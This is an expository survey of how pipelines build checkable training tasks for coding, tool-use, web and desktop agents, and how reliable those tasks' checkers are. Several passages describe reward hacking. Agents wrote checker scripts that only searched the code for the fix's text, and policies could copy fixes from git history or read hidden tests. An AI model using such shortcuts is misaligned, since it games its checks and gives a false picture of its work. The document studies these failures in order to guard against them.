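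The difference probably has little to do with the tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained on 500 rollouts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, their model scored 28.2%, less than a point above R2E-Gym's result with the same number of rollouts. As with *rStar-Coder*, training by imitation gives only weak evidence of how well the tests would work as rewards, because the model never searches for more wrong solutions that the tests accept.

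### The large collections of 2026

In 2026, several groups automated the forward route, including installation. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, give the fullest account of how many candidates survive. The group, from the company Nebius, started with pull requests from GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on the site:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
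| All pull requests | 29,511,758 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From sufficiently active repositories | 583,809 |
| Installation works and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Issue is clear enough, according to three language models | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

About 1 pull request in 920 became a task. Most of the pull requests dropped early were unusable because they had no tests, and therefore no checker. Of the 583,809 candidates that remained, 5.5% became tasks, and nearly all the others failed at installation and testing.

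An agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, had one try at installing each of 21,692 repositories. It read the files, ran commands and revised its installation script in response to errors. The pipeline then reused the script for every task from that repository. The agent succeeded on about a fifth of the repositories. More tries would help, since on 103 repositories with known correct installations, the best version of the agent succeeded 27.1% of the time on a single try, but at least one of ten tries succeeded for 62.7% of the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues allowed only one try because there were so many repositories. The agent's work cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task, and the 583,809 container builds also took about 26,400 hours of machine time. The tasks cover 20 programming languages.

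The largest set is *SWE-Universe*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team narrowed 33.3 million pull requests to about 1 million candidates and turned 75.9% of these into 717,122 tasks. Pull requests without linked issues supplied another 90,571 tasks.

The survival rate is so much higher partly because the agent worked on each pull request separately, for up to 100 turns. It could switch the code between its buggy and fixed states, and it had to write a script that failed in the first and succeeded in the second. If the script did not do both, the agent tried again, which raised the success rate on a held-out set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%. The standard was also looser. The script could run a test that the agent had written itself, and the acceptance rule did not require it to run the rest of the project's tests, which SWE-rebench V2 always ran.

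Some agents cheated while building the checkers. For a bug in a Scala program, one wrote a script that searched the source code for the text of the fix. Such a script passes the gate because the text is missing before the fix and present afterwards, but a policy could satisfy it by pasting in the text without fixing the bug. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect every script and reject those that never ran the code. Claude Opus 4.5 built an accepted script for 85.0% of 320 trial pull requests including such cheats, or 77.8% excluding them.

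In *SWE-Universe*, reinforcement learning with the scripts as the reward improved a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Training a larger model to imitate 500,000 successful rollouts raised its score from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on the multilingual version. The paper's headline figure, 75.3% for the company's flagship model, is less informative because the paper gives no score for the same model trained on other tasks.

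DeepSeek also mined pairs of issues and pull requests for its V3.2 model. According to Chen and colleagues, it used the same comparison of the code before and after the fix, but it has not disclosed the technical details. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a set built from 5,200 real repositories with automated installation. SWE-Gym, an earlier set of real bugs, drew on only 11. Using more repositories seems to help. Yang and colleagues kept the number of rollouts at 700 and drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, and the trained model's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories.

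Many of these task sets are now available through one interface. In July 2026, Prime Intellect announced a collection of about 365,000 tasks from 23 existing sources. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks, and 83,519 of those come from SWE-smith's injected bugs. The other tasks in the collection involve working in a command-line terminal or searching the web.

The totals overstate how many tasks are ready for training. They include all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, but Prime Intellect uses only 6,275 of them by default after running its own checks. It removed tasks with unreliable tests and whole languages whose containers were broken, so some of the excluded tasks may be sound. Scale-SWE kept a much larger share, 17,202 of 20,181 tasks. The remaining tasks can still reward wrong fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found this problem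 in rollouts from SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

### When the issue and the tests disagree

As Prime Intellect warned, a test may require a function name that only the original fix used. The issue usually doesn't mention that name, because the user who reported the bug had not seen the fix.

Badertdinov and colleagues found this problem when they ran seven models on 300 of their tasks and studied the failures. In other tasks, the issue depended on a web page that the policy might not be able to open, or a correct repair made tests of apparently unrelated code fail. Rejecting a repair for this last reason can be fair, since a good repair shouldn't break anything else. They had a language model label tasks with such problems, then compared a small sample of the labelled tasks with unproblematic ones of similar size. GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model, solved 34% of the unproblematic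 tasks within three attempts but 6% of the labelled ones.

Filtering out vague issues is difficult. Badertdinov and colleagues compared their filter's prompt with human judgments of SWE-bench issues and found a precision of 83%, a recall of 10% and an overall accuracy of 65%. Given that accuracy, the prompt apparently missed nine in ten of the issues that people considered too vague. The actual pipeline drops an issue if any of three models flags it as too vague, which should catch more, and this step removed a fifth of the tasks. A more direct remedy is to give the policy the details that the tests depend on. SWE-rebench V2 includes a generated list of the functions and classes that the tests use, with their names and inputs.

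A model that writes the issue can see the tests, so it can mention every requirement, but it may also reveal too much. Badertdinov and colleagues generated problem statements for about another 120,000 pull requests that had no issues. They checked the method on 509 pull requests that already had a careful human-written statement. According to a language-model judge, 23.0% of the generated statements revealed additional implementation details, and 2.4% revealed the solution.

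Yang and colleagues tested how issue text affects training, using 600 tasks and four kinds of text. Models trained with the original human issues scored 7.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and those trained with generated issues scored 7.7%. Training with issues that included the code of a failing test led to a score of 7.3%, which is within the margin of error, but that model tried to reproduce the bug before fixing it in only 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 after training on generated issues. Jain and colleagues also found almost no difference between real and generated tasks (28.0% and 27.8%). On this evidence, generated issues are about as good as real ones for imitation, though both comparisons used only a few hundred rollouts.

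### Are injected bugs like real ones?

SWE-smith makes bugs in several ways, which allows a comparison. The last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a small model (7 billion parameters) after training on 507 rollouts from each kind:

| Source of the bug | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Median lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 3 | 5.7% |
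| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program makes a random change, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 0 | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 14 | 9.2% |

The pipeline also combines several of these bugs into one larger task, which almost always works (96.9%).

Training on real bugs, restored by undoing pull requests, led to the best score. Random changes, which are the least like anything a programmer would do, did about as well, given margins of error of about 1.7 points. Bugs that a model inserted on request were clearly the worst for training, although they were the most likely to break a test. They were also the smallest. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 involves 34 changed lines in three files.

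The bugs in the rewritten functions arose when the model tried to implement a function correctly and failed, so they are at least natural mistakes for a language model. In Self-play SWE-RL, the policy creates the bugs that it then learns to repair.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) instead trains a model to insert bugs by reversing real fixes, so that it learns to turn corrected code back into faulty code. The model can then put similar bugs into other projects. Bugs from its two versions were judged more likely to occur in real software development in 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons, a modest lead. It is less clear whether training on more realistic bugs also produces better models, given how well SWE-smith's random changes performed.

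### Answers left in the container

A policy can also copy the answer from the repository's history, which normally comes with the code, instead of working it out. If the pipeline restores aiohttp's files to the day before the fix but leaves the later commits in the container, the policy can look up the fix there. If the bug was injected, the policy could find the correct code in the earlier commits.

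The policy may also have access to the tests. In the original SWE-smith, it could see and run the failing tests. The version that Prime Intellect describes removes them from the current commit but leaves them in the previous one, where Prime Intellect's scoring program retrieves them. R2E-Gym's containers hold the scoring tests in a readable folder, and Multi-SWE's hold both the tests and the scoring scripts. Prime Intellect now hides these files until the rollout is over. It also deleted references to GitHub issues and pull requests from the SWE-rebench V2 problem statements, because a policy with internet access could follow them to the fix. Jain and colleagues avoided that risk by giving their agent no internet access.

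Makers have to close these routes in advance, because the tests cannot detect a copied fix. The copied code is correct, so it passes.

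## How does a model build a whole tool-use environment from scratch?

A code repository supplies working software, and usually tests that programmers wrote. The software behind a shop, a bank or a booking site is mostly private, and its owners are unlikely to let a policy place thousands of practice orders in it. Several groups have therefore had language models write such applications, along with their data, tasks and checkers. The shop with order 17 is a small example. The policy acts only by calling tools such as "cancel order" and "issue refund", and never sees a screen.

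*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline, Agent World Model, in detail. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. Apart from the prompts, people contributed little more than a list of 100 popular websites.

### From a website's name to a working application

The model writes the tasks before the software so that the tasks can serve as requirements for it. First, GPT-5 generates scenarios by taking a few example services and proposing more, some real (such as Spotify and Gmail) and some invented (such as ClinicPaws, a booking system for vets). A filter keeps services that mainly create, read, change and delete records. It rejects news sites, encyclopedias and search engines, because a model can make up a price or a delivery date but not a useful archive of articles.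 Another filter removes near-duplicates.

For each scenario, GPT-5 then writes ten tasks. One task for an online shop is to find an order for a pressure cooker from the last six months, request a return because the item is defective, and have the refund sent to the original payment method. Each task must contain the names, dates and amounts that the policy needs. The policy starts each task already logged in, and no task depends on clicking a button.

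The ten tasks determine the database. Cancelling an order, for example, requires a table of orders with a status column. GPT-5 designs only the tables that the tasks need, an average of 18.5 per environment, and fills them with the records that must exist before each task can begin, such as a recent order for a pressure cooker. It also adds records that don't match, so that the policy has to exclude them when it searches. The average environment holds 129 records, or about seven per table. A policy can often read a whole table of that size, whereas in a real shop it would have to search.

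Next, GPT-5 writes a specification that gives each tool's name, inputs and outputs, and then writes the program for the tools. In trial runs without the specification, the long programs often had inconsistent interfaces. A finished environment has about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of Python. The policy reaches the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. Finally, GPT-5 writes a checking function for each task.

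After generating a component, the pipeline runs it. If the code fails, GPT-5 receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. Retries are rarely needed, since 87 to 88% of the databases, data sets and tool programs succeed, with an average of about 1.1 attempts. But the test is shallow. The tool program passes if it starts, answers a status request and lists its tools, and a database passes if fewer than 10% of its tables failed. The pipeline doesn't write a reference solution, so it can't run the half of the gate that tests whether a checker accepts a correct result, or show that the task can be completed with the tools provided.

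Wang and colleagues put the cost at $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment with its ten tasks, each environment costs 57 cents and each task about 6 cents, which is about the same as the cheapest tasks made from repositories. The fee for checking functions may cover only 100 tasks rather than 1,000, but that would raise the cost per task to no more than 8 cents. The tool specifications account for over 40% of the cost.

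### What the checking function examines

In one task for the imitation of Spotify, the policy must save the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The checking function receives copies of the database from before and after the rollout. It looks up the playlist and the song, compares the playlist's tracks in the two copies, and returns several facts, including the newly added tracks and whether "Blinding Lights" is among them.

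A judge, again GPT-5, sets the reward after reading the function's output, the rollout and a written description of success. It gives 1 if the policy completed the task, 0.1 if it partly completed it, and 0 if it failed because of its own mistake or a fault in the environment. The reward is therefore not strictly verifiable, but Wang and colleagues found that combining the code with a judge trained better models than using either alone.

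They had good reason to want a judge. The function looks up one recording with the right title and artist. If the generated data contained both a single and an album version, and the policy added the one the function didn't look up, the function would report that the song was missing. A judge could still find the title among the newly added tracks. The function also reads only one playlist. If the policy deleted another playlist, the function's output would not change, and the judge would have to detect the deletion in the rollout. The shop's query misses the cancellation of order 18 for the same reason.

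### How many of the environments work?

To check the quality of the environments, Wang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review a sample of 100. The same models also reviewed environments from EnvScaler, a competing pipeline that starts from existing sets of tasks and built 191 environments. In each cell, the first figure comes from GPT-5.1 and the second from Claude:

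| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74%, 83% | 88%, 83% |
| Bugs per environment | 4.13, 2.70 | 1.82, 2.21 |
| Tasks that bugs made impossible | 14.0%, 11.5% | 57.1%, 46.8% |

Most environments contain bugs, but most of Agent World Model's bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs. EnvScaler has fewer bugs per environment, but according to the reviewers they block about half its tasks. These figures come from one team's audit of a rival's work, and the reviewers disagree considerably about the number of bugs, so the exact values deserve some caution. But the gap in blocked tasks is large enough that it is probably real.

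Agent World Model's instructions may cause some of the bugs. Wang and colleagues examined the bugs by hand and attributed 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code failed to handle, such as missing or out-of-range values. The prompt for the tool program forbids error handling and any validation beyond data types. Such code is shorter and perhaps more likely to start on the first attempt, but it lacks the checks that would have prevented many of these bugs.

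Using a different generator doesn't eliminate the bugs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the environments, 99% of the tool programs ran, but 89% of the environments still had bugs. With Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, 77% of the programs ran and every environment had bugs. Evidently, a program can run and still have bugs that an automatic repair loop won't detect.

About 4% of training rollouts ended in an environment error. That is lower than the share of blocked tasks, possibly because many bugs produce a wrong answer without an error message. Between 24% and 28% of tasks, depending on the model, were never solved during training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but broken tasks would also go unsolved. If the audit is right, they could account for up to half of the unsolved tasks.

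A blocked task can do more harm than wasting computing time, because the judge gives a reward of 0.1 for partial completion. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards, but suppose 16 rollouts attempt an impossible task, and the judge gives one of them 0.1 and the others 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward, so the lone 0.1 gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone 1 would. The policy then learns to imitate whatever the judge wrongly rewarded as progress, as strongly as if that rollout had solved the task.

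### What training in these environments achieved

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments, which contained 3,315 usable tasks. They tested the models on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. All scores are percentages:

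| Model size | Trained in | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | no environments | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| | Agent World Model | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| | EnvScaler | 54.1 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 billion | no environments | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| | EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 14 billion | no environments | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
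| | Agent World Model | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Agent World Model improved every model on every benchmark, although none of the benchmarks influenced its tasks. In all nine comparisons, it also did better than training with a language model that imitated the tools' responses.

The detailed results are less impressive. The largest gains are on BFCLv3, where the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 12 points, but almost all of this came from tests with a single request. On the tests with several turns, which most resemble the training environments, its score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%, and the smallest model's score fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also sorted the BFCLv3 tests by the number of tool calls required, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on those needing the fewest calls but 1.1 on those needing the most. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply a test set of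 179 tasks, so the improvements there amount to one extra task for the smallest model, eight for the middle one and seven for the largest.

Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the test interface. In Agent World Model, the policy has two commands, one to list the available tools and one to call a tool by name. Wang and colleagues adapted the outside benchmarks to the same two commands. They translated the calls into each benchmark's own format so that formatting wouldn't affect the scores, but their models had still used the two commands throughout training. The EnvScaler models presumably had not, which might help explain their sharp decline on BFCLv3.

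EnvScaler's clear lead on τ²-bench, about 6 points at both sizes, is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks it starts from overlap with the benchmark. EnvScaler's models also learned by imitation before reinforcement learning, and Agent World Model doesn't include conversations with customers, which τ²-bench requires. Still, a collection in which bugs apparently block half the tasks produced the better customer-service models, so a count of bugs is a poor guide to how useful a collection will be for a particular purpose.

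The result also depends heavily on how training handles long histories. To keep long rollouts manageable, Wang and colleagues let the policy see only the most recent turns, and they shortened the histories in the same way during training. When they trained and tested the smallest model on full histories, it barely improved, even though the environments were the same. Its score rose from 54.9% to 55.4% on BFCLv3 and from 15.8% to 15.9% on τ²-bench, and stayed at 6.1% on MCP-Universe.

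Wang and colleagues also varied the number of environments. With only 10, the smallest model became much worse than before training, probably because it adapted too closely to those few applications. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. This suggests that more environments help, but the number of tasks also rose, since ten environments contain at most 100 tasks. ReSyn's experiment with puzzles kept the total number of tasks fixed and found no steady benefit from variety.

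### DeepSeek's solver and checker

DeepSeek's pipeline includes a reference solution, which Agent World Model lacks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that built 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. These are separate from the 24,667 GitHub tasks that the company used for the same model.

The agent starts with a type of task, such as planning a trip, and a container with a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools to query it. It then proposes a simple task and writes a Python solution function to produce an answer and a verification function to check it. The solution function can call the tools and do calculations, but it can't read the database directly, so a working solution shows that the tools are sufficient. This restriction guards against the blocked tasks in Agent World Model. Once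 the answer passes the check, the agent makes the task harder, updates both functions and adds tools if necessary.

In the published example, the task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. As with the exam timetable, it is much easier to check a trip plan than to find one that meets all the rules.

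If the verification function rejects the solution, the agent revises either one until the solution passes, which risks weakening a correct check. Suppose the solution books the same restaurant for lunch and dinner, and the verification function correctly rejects it. The agent can make the solution choose another restaurant, or it can make the check compare restaurants only between different days. Either revision lets the solution pass, but the second leaves a checker that rewards the mistake.

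The functions can also agree from the start because the same model misread the task when writing both. It might count the attraction ticket towards the 350-yuan limit for meals. The solution function then finds a trip within this tighter budget, and the verification function accepts it. A policy that spends 300 yuan on meals and 100 on the ticket has followed the instructions but gets no reward. Agreement shows only that the verification function accepts one answer, which may itself be wrong.

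DeepSeek then keeps only the tasks that its model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This removes checkers that reject everything, but a checker that is too lenient passes the filter more easily than a sound one. Testing each checker on deliberately faulty trips could expose the lenient ones. *CodeContests-O* similarly runs its tests on programs known to be wrong, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions no such step.

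The tasks are at least difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier version of DeepSeek's model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. With four attempts per task, GPT-5's success rate rose to 82%, so another company's model can satisfy most of the checkers. This is mild evidence that the checkers don't impose hidden or arbitrary requirements, but they could still be too lenient.

DeepSeek also trained a model only on these generated tasks, and it improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark. A model that had reinforcement learning only on search and programming did not improve on them. Comparing these two models is more relevant for a developer deciding whether generated applications add anything to tasks from real repositories. But according to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek has released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outsiders can't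 inspect the checkers or repeat the experiment.

### Starting from documentation or web data

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, obtains its expected results in a safer way. It starts from the documentation of existing tools. A language model designs a database structure that suits the tools and writes Python code for each one. It then identifies which tools can use one another's output. In the shop, "find customer by email" could lead to "list orders" and then to "cancel order". A program follows these links at random to produce sequences of tools. The model joins some of the sequences and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up prices.

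The model then fills the database and writes a request that the sequence would fulfil. The pipeline runs the sequence and saves the final state of the database. During training, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the database in exactly that state, and 0 otherwise.

A real sequence of calls produced the expected state, so the tools can reach it. Comparing the whole database also catches side effects, so this checker would reject a policy that cancelled order 18 as well as order 17. But it would still reject the refund in two payments. The request can also introduce errors, because the model rewrites it at the end to contain only the necessary information. If the model removes a detail that determined the final state, a sensible policy may fulfil the request and still fail.

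Cai and colleagues made 1,078 tasks in 10 environments and used them to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on τ²-bench rose from 26.3% to 76.3% for telecom tasks, from 58.8% to 74.8% for retail, and from 58% to 62% for airlines. Cai and colleagues classify τ²-bench as similar to the training material, so these gains are weak evidence of broader ability. On a second benchmark, VitaBench, the model's score on tasks that combine several kinds of service rose only from 16.0% to 17.5%.

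Training on ten environments produced a large gain in *AutoForge* but made Agent World Model's policy worse. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. *AutoForge* had about ten times as many tasks per environment, a larger model, an imitation stage and a more familiar test. Still, the comparison suggests that ten environments can be enough, at least for work that resembles them.

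*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, is a separate project from Agent World Model. Its central idea is to use real data, so the model doesn't have to invent every customer and price, although it still writes the tools. The themes come from descriptions of existing MCP services, tool documentation and companies' product plans. For each theme, an agent searches the web for suitable data, turns it into a database and expands the database over several rounds. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

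The quality test for those tools is lenient. A coding agent writes each tool and some tests for it, and the pipeline keeps the tool if it passes more than half of them. The test for tasks is more useful, because an agent attempts each task five times. If the task has a generated checking script, at least two attempts must pass. Otherwise, at least two must reach the same answer, and a judge later scores the rollouts using a rubric.

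These tests suggest that the tasks are solvable, but a strong ByteDance model solved most of the finished tasks in only one of ten attempts. This is surprising because another agent had solved these tasks in at least two of five attempts. The most likely explanation is that the pipeline made them harder afterwards, since it also rewrites instructions to hide tool names and required steps. Some of the added difficulty could therefore come from vague instructions.

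*Agent-World* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on τ²-bench and 8.9% on MCP-Mark, where a general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 5.8%. The smaller model was first trained to imitate 40,000 rollouts from a ByteDance model, then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the result came from the rewards.

Other pipelines start with material that is closer to a checkable task. CodeGym turns coding problems into tool-use environments, and ASTRA starts from questions broken down into smaller questions and answers. Pipelines that have to invent less can make fewer mistakes about the right answer, but they have less control over which kinds of work they cover. For example, Agent World Model can generate an environment for a veterinary clinic as easily as one for a music service, but a collection of coding problems doesn't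 include either kind of work.

### Tasks for the command line

In a command-line task, the environment is a container with files and installed programs, and the policy can type any command instead of using purpose-built tools. LiteCoder-Terminal and Envs-FORGE both generate such tasks. Because the parts of a task are closely connected, Envs-FORGE rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together.

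Suppose a task is to calculate the total sales in a spreadsheet, and a model makes it harder by adding refunds to the file. The model must then update the instruction to specify whether refunds count, the solution to subtract them if they do, and the tests to check for the new total. If it changes only the file and the instruction, the old solution will still pass the old tests even though both are wrong.

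## How are websites and desktop programs turned into checkable tasks?

Much everyday software doesn't offer outsiders tools like those in Agent World Model, so an agent has to read the page, click, scroll and type as a person does. To learn this, it needs websites and desktop programs to practise on.

Live websites are poorly suited to training agents. A shop can change its prices and layout overnight, which may change the right answer to a task, and a developer can't return the site to the same starting state for every rollout. An agent's mistakes can also have real consequences, such as an unwanted order. Many sites also try to block agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had to drop 80 of the 300 tasks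 in a benchmark of live websites because of such blocks.

Developers also can't query a live site's database to check what the policy changed, so they have to rely on a judge that sees only what the policy saw. Chae and colleagues give the example of a policy that never reaches the recipe it was supposed to find. The judge may still accept the result because it contains information that looks relevant.

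### From a page to a checked task

The usual remedy is to have a coding agent rebuild the site. In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues' system, the agent uses GPT-5.2 and starts from screenshots of the real site. It writes the pages, the code behind them, a database, a Python library that other programs can use to query the database, and scripts to start and reset the site. Then it tests the copy in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. The process, including writing the tasks, takes an average of 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site, far less than AI companies pay for a replica.

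One of the copied sites is apartments.com, where one task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. A language model writes both the instruction and a short program that runs the same search through the Python library. The program returns Reed-Hill Apartments, which shows that the task has an answer and gives the checker that answer. The policy has no access to the library and must find the apartment in the browser.

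If a task changes something, the checker can examine the final state of the database. Suppose the task also required the policy to save the apartment to its favourites. After the rollout, the checker would look up the policy's account and return 1 if the saved listings included Reed-Hill. Only the company could run that query on the real site.

A checker with access to the database can still be wrong. If it only tests whether the answer contains the name "Reed-Hill Apartments", a policy can pass by listing every apartment in the city. If the library and the page share a sorting bug that puts $1,050 before $900, the checker accepts the wrong apartment and rejects a policy that gives the cheaper one.

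Four graduate students examined 30 cases for Chae and colleagues. They found that 90% of the tasks could be carried out, but the checker gave the right verdict in only 76% of cases. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that resetting the site had filled it with different random data, while the checker still expected the old answer. Chae and colleagues say that rerunning the short program after each reset reliably finds and fixes such errors.

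The paper reports 149 recreated sites and 7,400 tasks. But in its failure analysis, 39 of 136 sites did not work, often because the agent had left out a startup script or the pipeline could not generate tasks. Training used 97 sites.

### Building the site around its tasks

A site invented for training doesn't have to match a real one, so its maker can design it for checking. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore", and a screenshot of an unrelated site whose visual style it copies. As in Agent World Model, the language model writes the tasks first and derives the data and functions from them. It then writes tests for the functions that the tasks need and repairs the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Other parts of the site may stay broken, on the assumption that bugs there won't affect the reward. Each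 site costs about $1.93.

The checker reads data that the site stores in the browser, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The model also adds checkpoints to the site's code, which record when the policy completes a step. For a purchase, the steps might be submitting a search, viewing a product, adding it to the cart and checking out. The policy earns part of the reward for each step.

Partial rewards let GRPO learn from more tasks, because fewer groups of attempts end with identical scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 4,000 tasks four times. The four scores differed on 767 tasks with partial rewards, compared with 174 when only complete success counted. But checkpoints can penalize valid alternative routes. If a checkpoint requires a search, a policy that finds the product through a category menu could lose part of the reward for a correct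 purchase.

*AutoWebWorld* (2026) defines the whole site as a finite-state machine before generating any pages. A state consists of the current page and a few recorded facts, such as whether the cart is empty. Each action has a condition and an effect. "Pay", for instance, might require a delivery address and change the order's status to "paid". The checker tests whether the final state is one of the goal states. A validator confirms that at least one sequence of actions leads to each goal, which rules out tasks that are impossible under the specification. A task can still be impossible on the generated website if the site doesn't follow the specification, for example if its "Pay" button does nothing.

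### Generating desktop tasks

Desktop programs store their state in more places than websites do. The result of a task may be in a document, a program's settings, a database or the operating system. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that creates tasks of this kind and then tries to break their checkers. The team used the pipeline to train UI-Mate, a 27-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots.

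The pipeline draws its instructions from public collections of computer tasks, real documents, and steps at which earlier rollouts failed. It also lists what each program can do, so it can generate more tasks for neglected functions. For each instruction, a language model works out which files the task needs. It copies real ones from an index of openly available documents, spreadsheets and media, and generates a file only if the index has nothing suitable. Generated files tend to be short and uniform, which can make a task unrealistically easy. The setup code also varies the wallpaper, desktop layout and program settings so the policy doesn't learn to depend on them.

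A finished task bundle contains the instruction, the starting state, a completed reference state and a checker. A generator agent builds the two states. A separate agent writes the checker from the task specification without seeing how the generator reached the reference state, which should make the checker less likely to require one particular method. Automatic checks then reject inconsistent bundles, and the rest go through the gate.

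*UI-Mate* treats the gate as only a first step because the reference state and the checker can share a misunderstanding. A second stage, called evaluator refinement, therefore examines the bundle again. It first breaks the checker's verdict into a separate result for each requirement, and then tries two kinds of probe:

- A hard negative is a plausible but wrong result, made by altering a successful one. The checker should reject it.
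- An alternative positive is a correct result that differs from the reference. The checker should accept it.

Suppose the instruction is to sort a spreadsheet of expenses by amount, largest first. The first checker confirms that the amounts are in descending order, and it passes the gate. To create a hard negative, the refinement stage sorts only the amounts and leaves the descriptions where they were, so the rent is now listed with the price of a train ticket. The checker accepts this incorrect spreadsheet, which shows that it tests too little.

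If the checker is repaired to compare the whole spreadsheet with the reference, it rejects the hard negative and passes the gate. But two $40 expenses can appear in either order, so it also wrongly rejects an alternative positive that swaps them. A better repair tests that the amounts are in descending order and that each one still has its original description. A change that removes false positives can easily create false negatives, so a repaired checker must be tested again with both kinds of probe, as the Tencent team requires.

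Real rollouts may also reveal that a program stores a correct result in an unexpected format, that the setup code produced the wrong starting state, or that the policy has found a shortcut. The pipeline then makes a limited number of repairs to the setup, the reference state, the checker or, if the request was ambiguous, the instruction. It reverses any change that improves one result but violates another requirement. A task enters reinforcement learning only if it has no serious setup faults and its checker has accepted correct results and rejected incorrect ones.

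This is a much stricter test than the gate or the agreement between DeepSeek's solver and checker. But the probes cover only errors that a person or model has thought of. If every agent reads "largest first" as applying within each month, the probes may contain the same mistake.

UI-Mate scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena. On the team's own benchmark of 100 office tasks, it completed 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for the Qwen model it started from. These results are weak evidence that evaluator refinement itself helped, because the model was also trained to imitate successful rollouts and human recordings.

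### Are the clones too buggy to use?

One researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means letting a language model write a program without carefully inspecting the result. The researcher saw good reasons to use clones but thought a large share of the existing ones were worthless.

Measurements of unrepaired sites support this complaint. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Simple automatic checks for problems such as broken links and invalid data raised that share to 53.2%. In the full method, language models also look for contradictions between pages and for missing steps in each task. This raised the share to 94.8% and took about 18 minutes per site. People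 who tried the tasks succeeded 36.9% of the time before the repairs and 91.4% after.

The repairs also mattered for training. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left out the check that each task was possible, the trained policy's success rate on new generated sites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. That policy had fewer than 10 million parameters, however, so the size of the effect may differ for large language models. EnvScaler's models, for example, did well on customer service despite many blocked tasks.

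A clone can also work perfectly and still be unlike the original. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have paid much less attention to the fidelity of generated environments than to their correctness. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Its system records a real site's structure, images and fonts, and how the page changes after each action. One agent builds a copy from these records, and a second agent, which can't edit the code, compares the copy with them. The first agent then repairs the copy or, if the records don't show what should have happened, the system returns to the real site to collect more. WebArena-Infinity, which Xie and colleagues mention, also alternates between generating a site and testing it.

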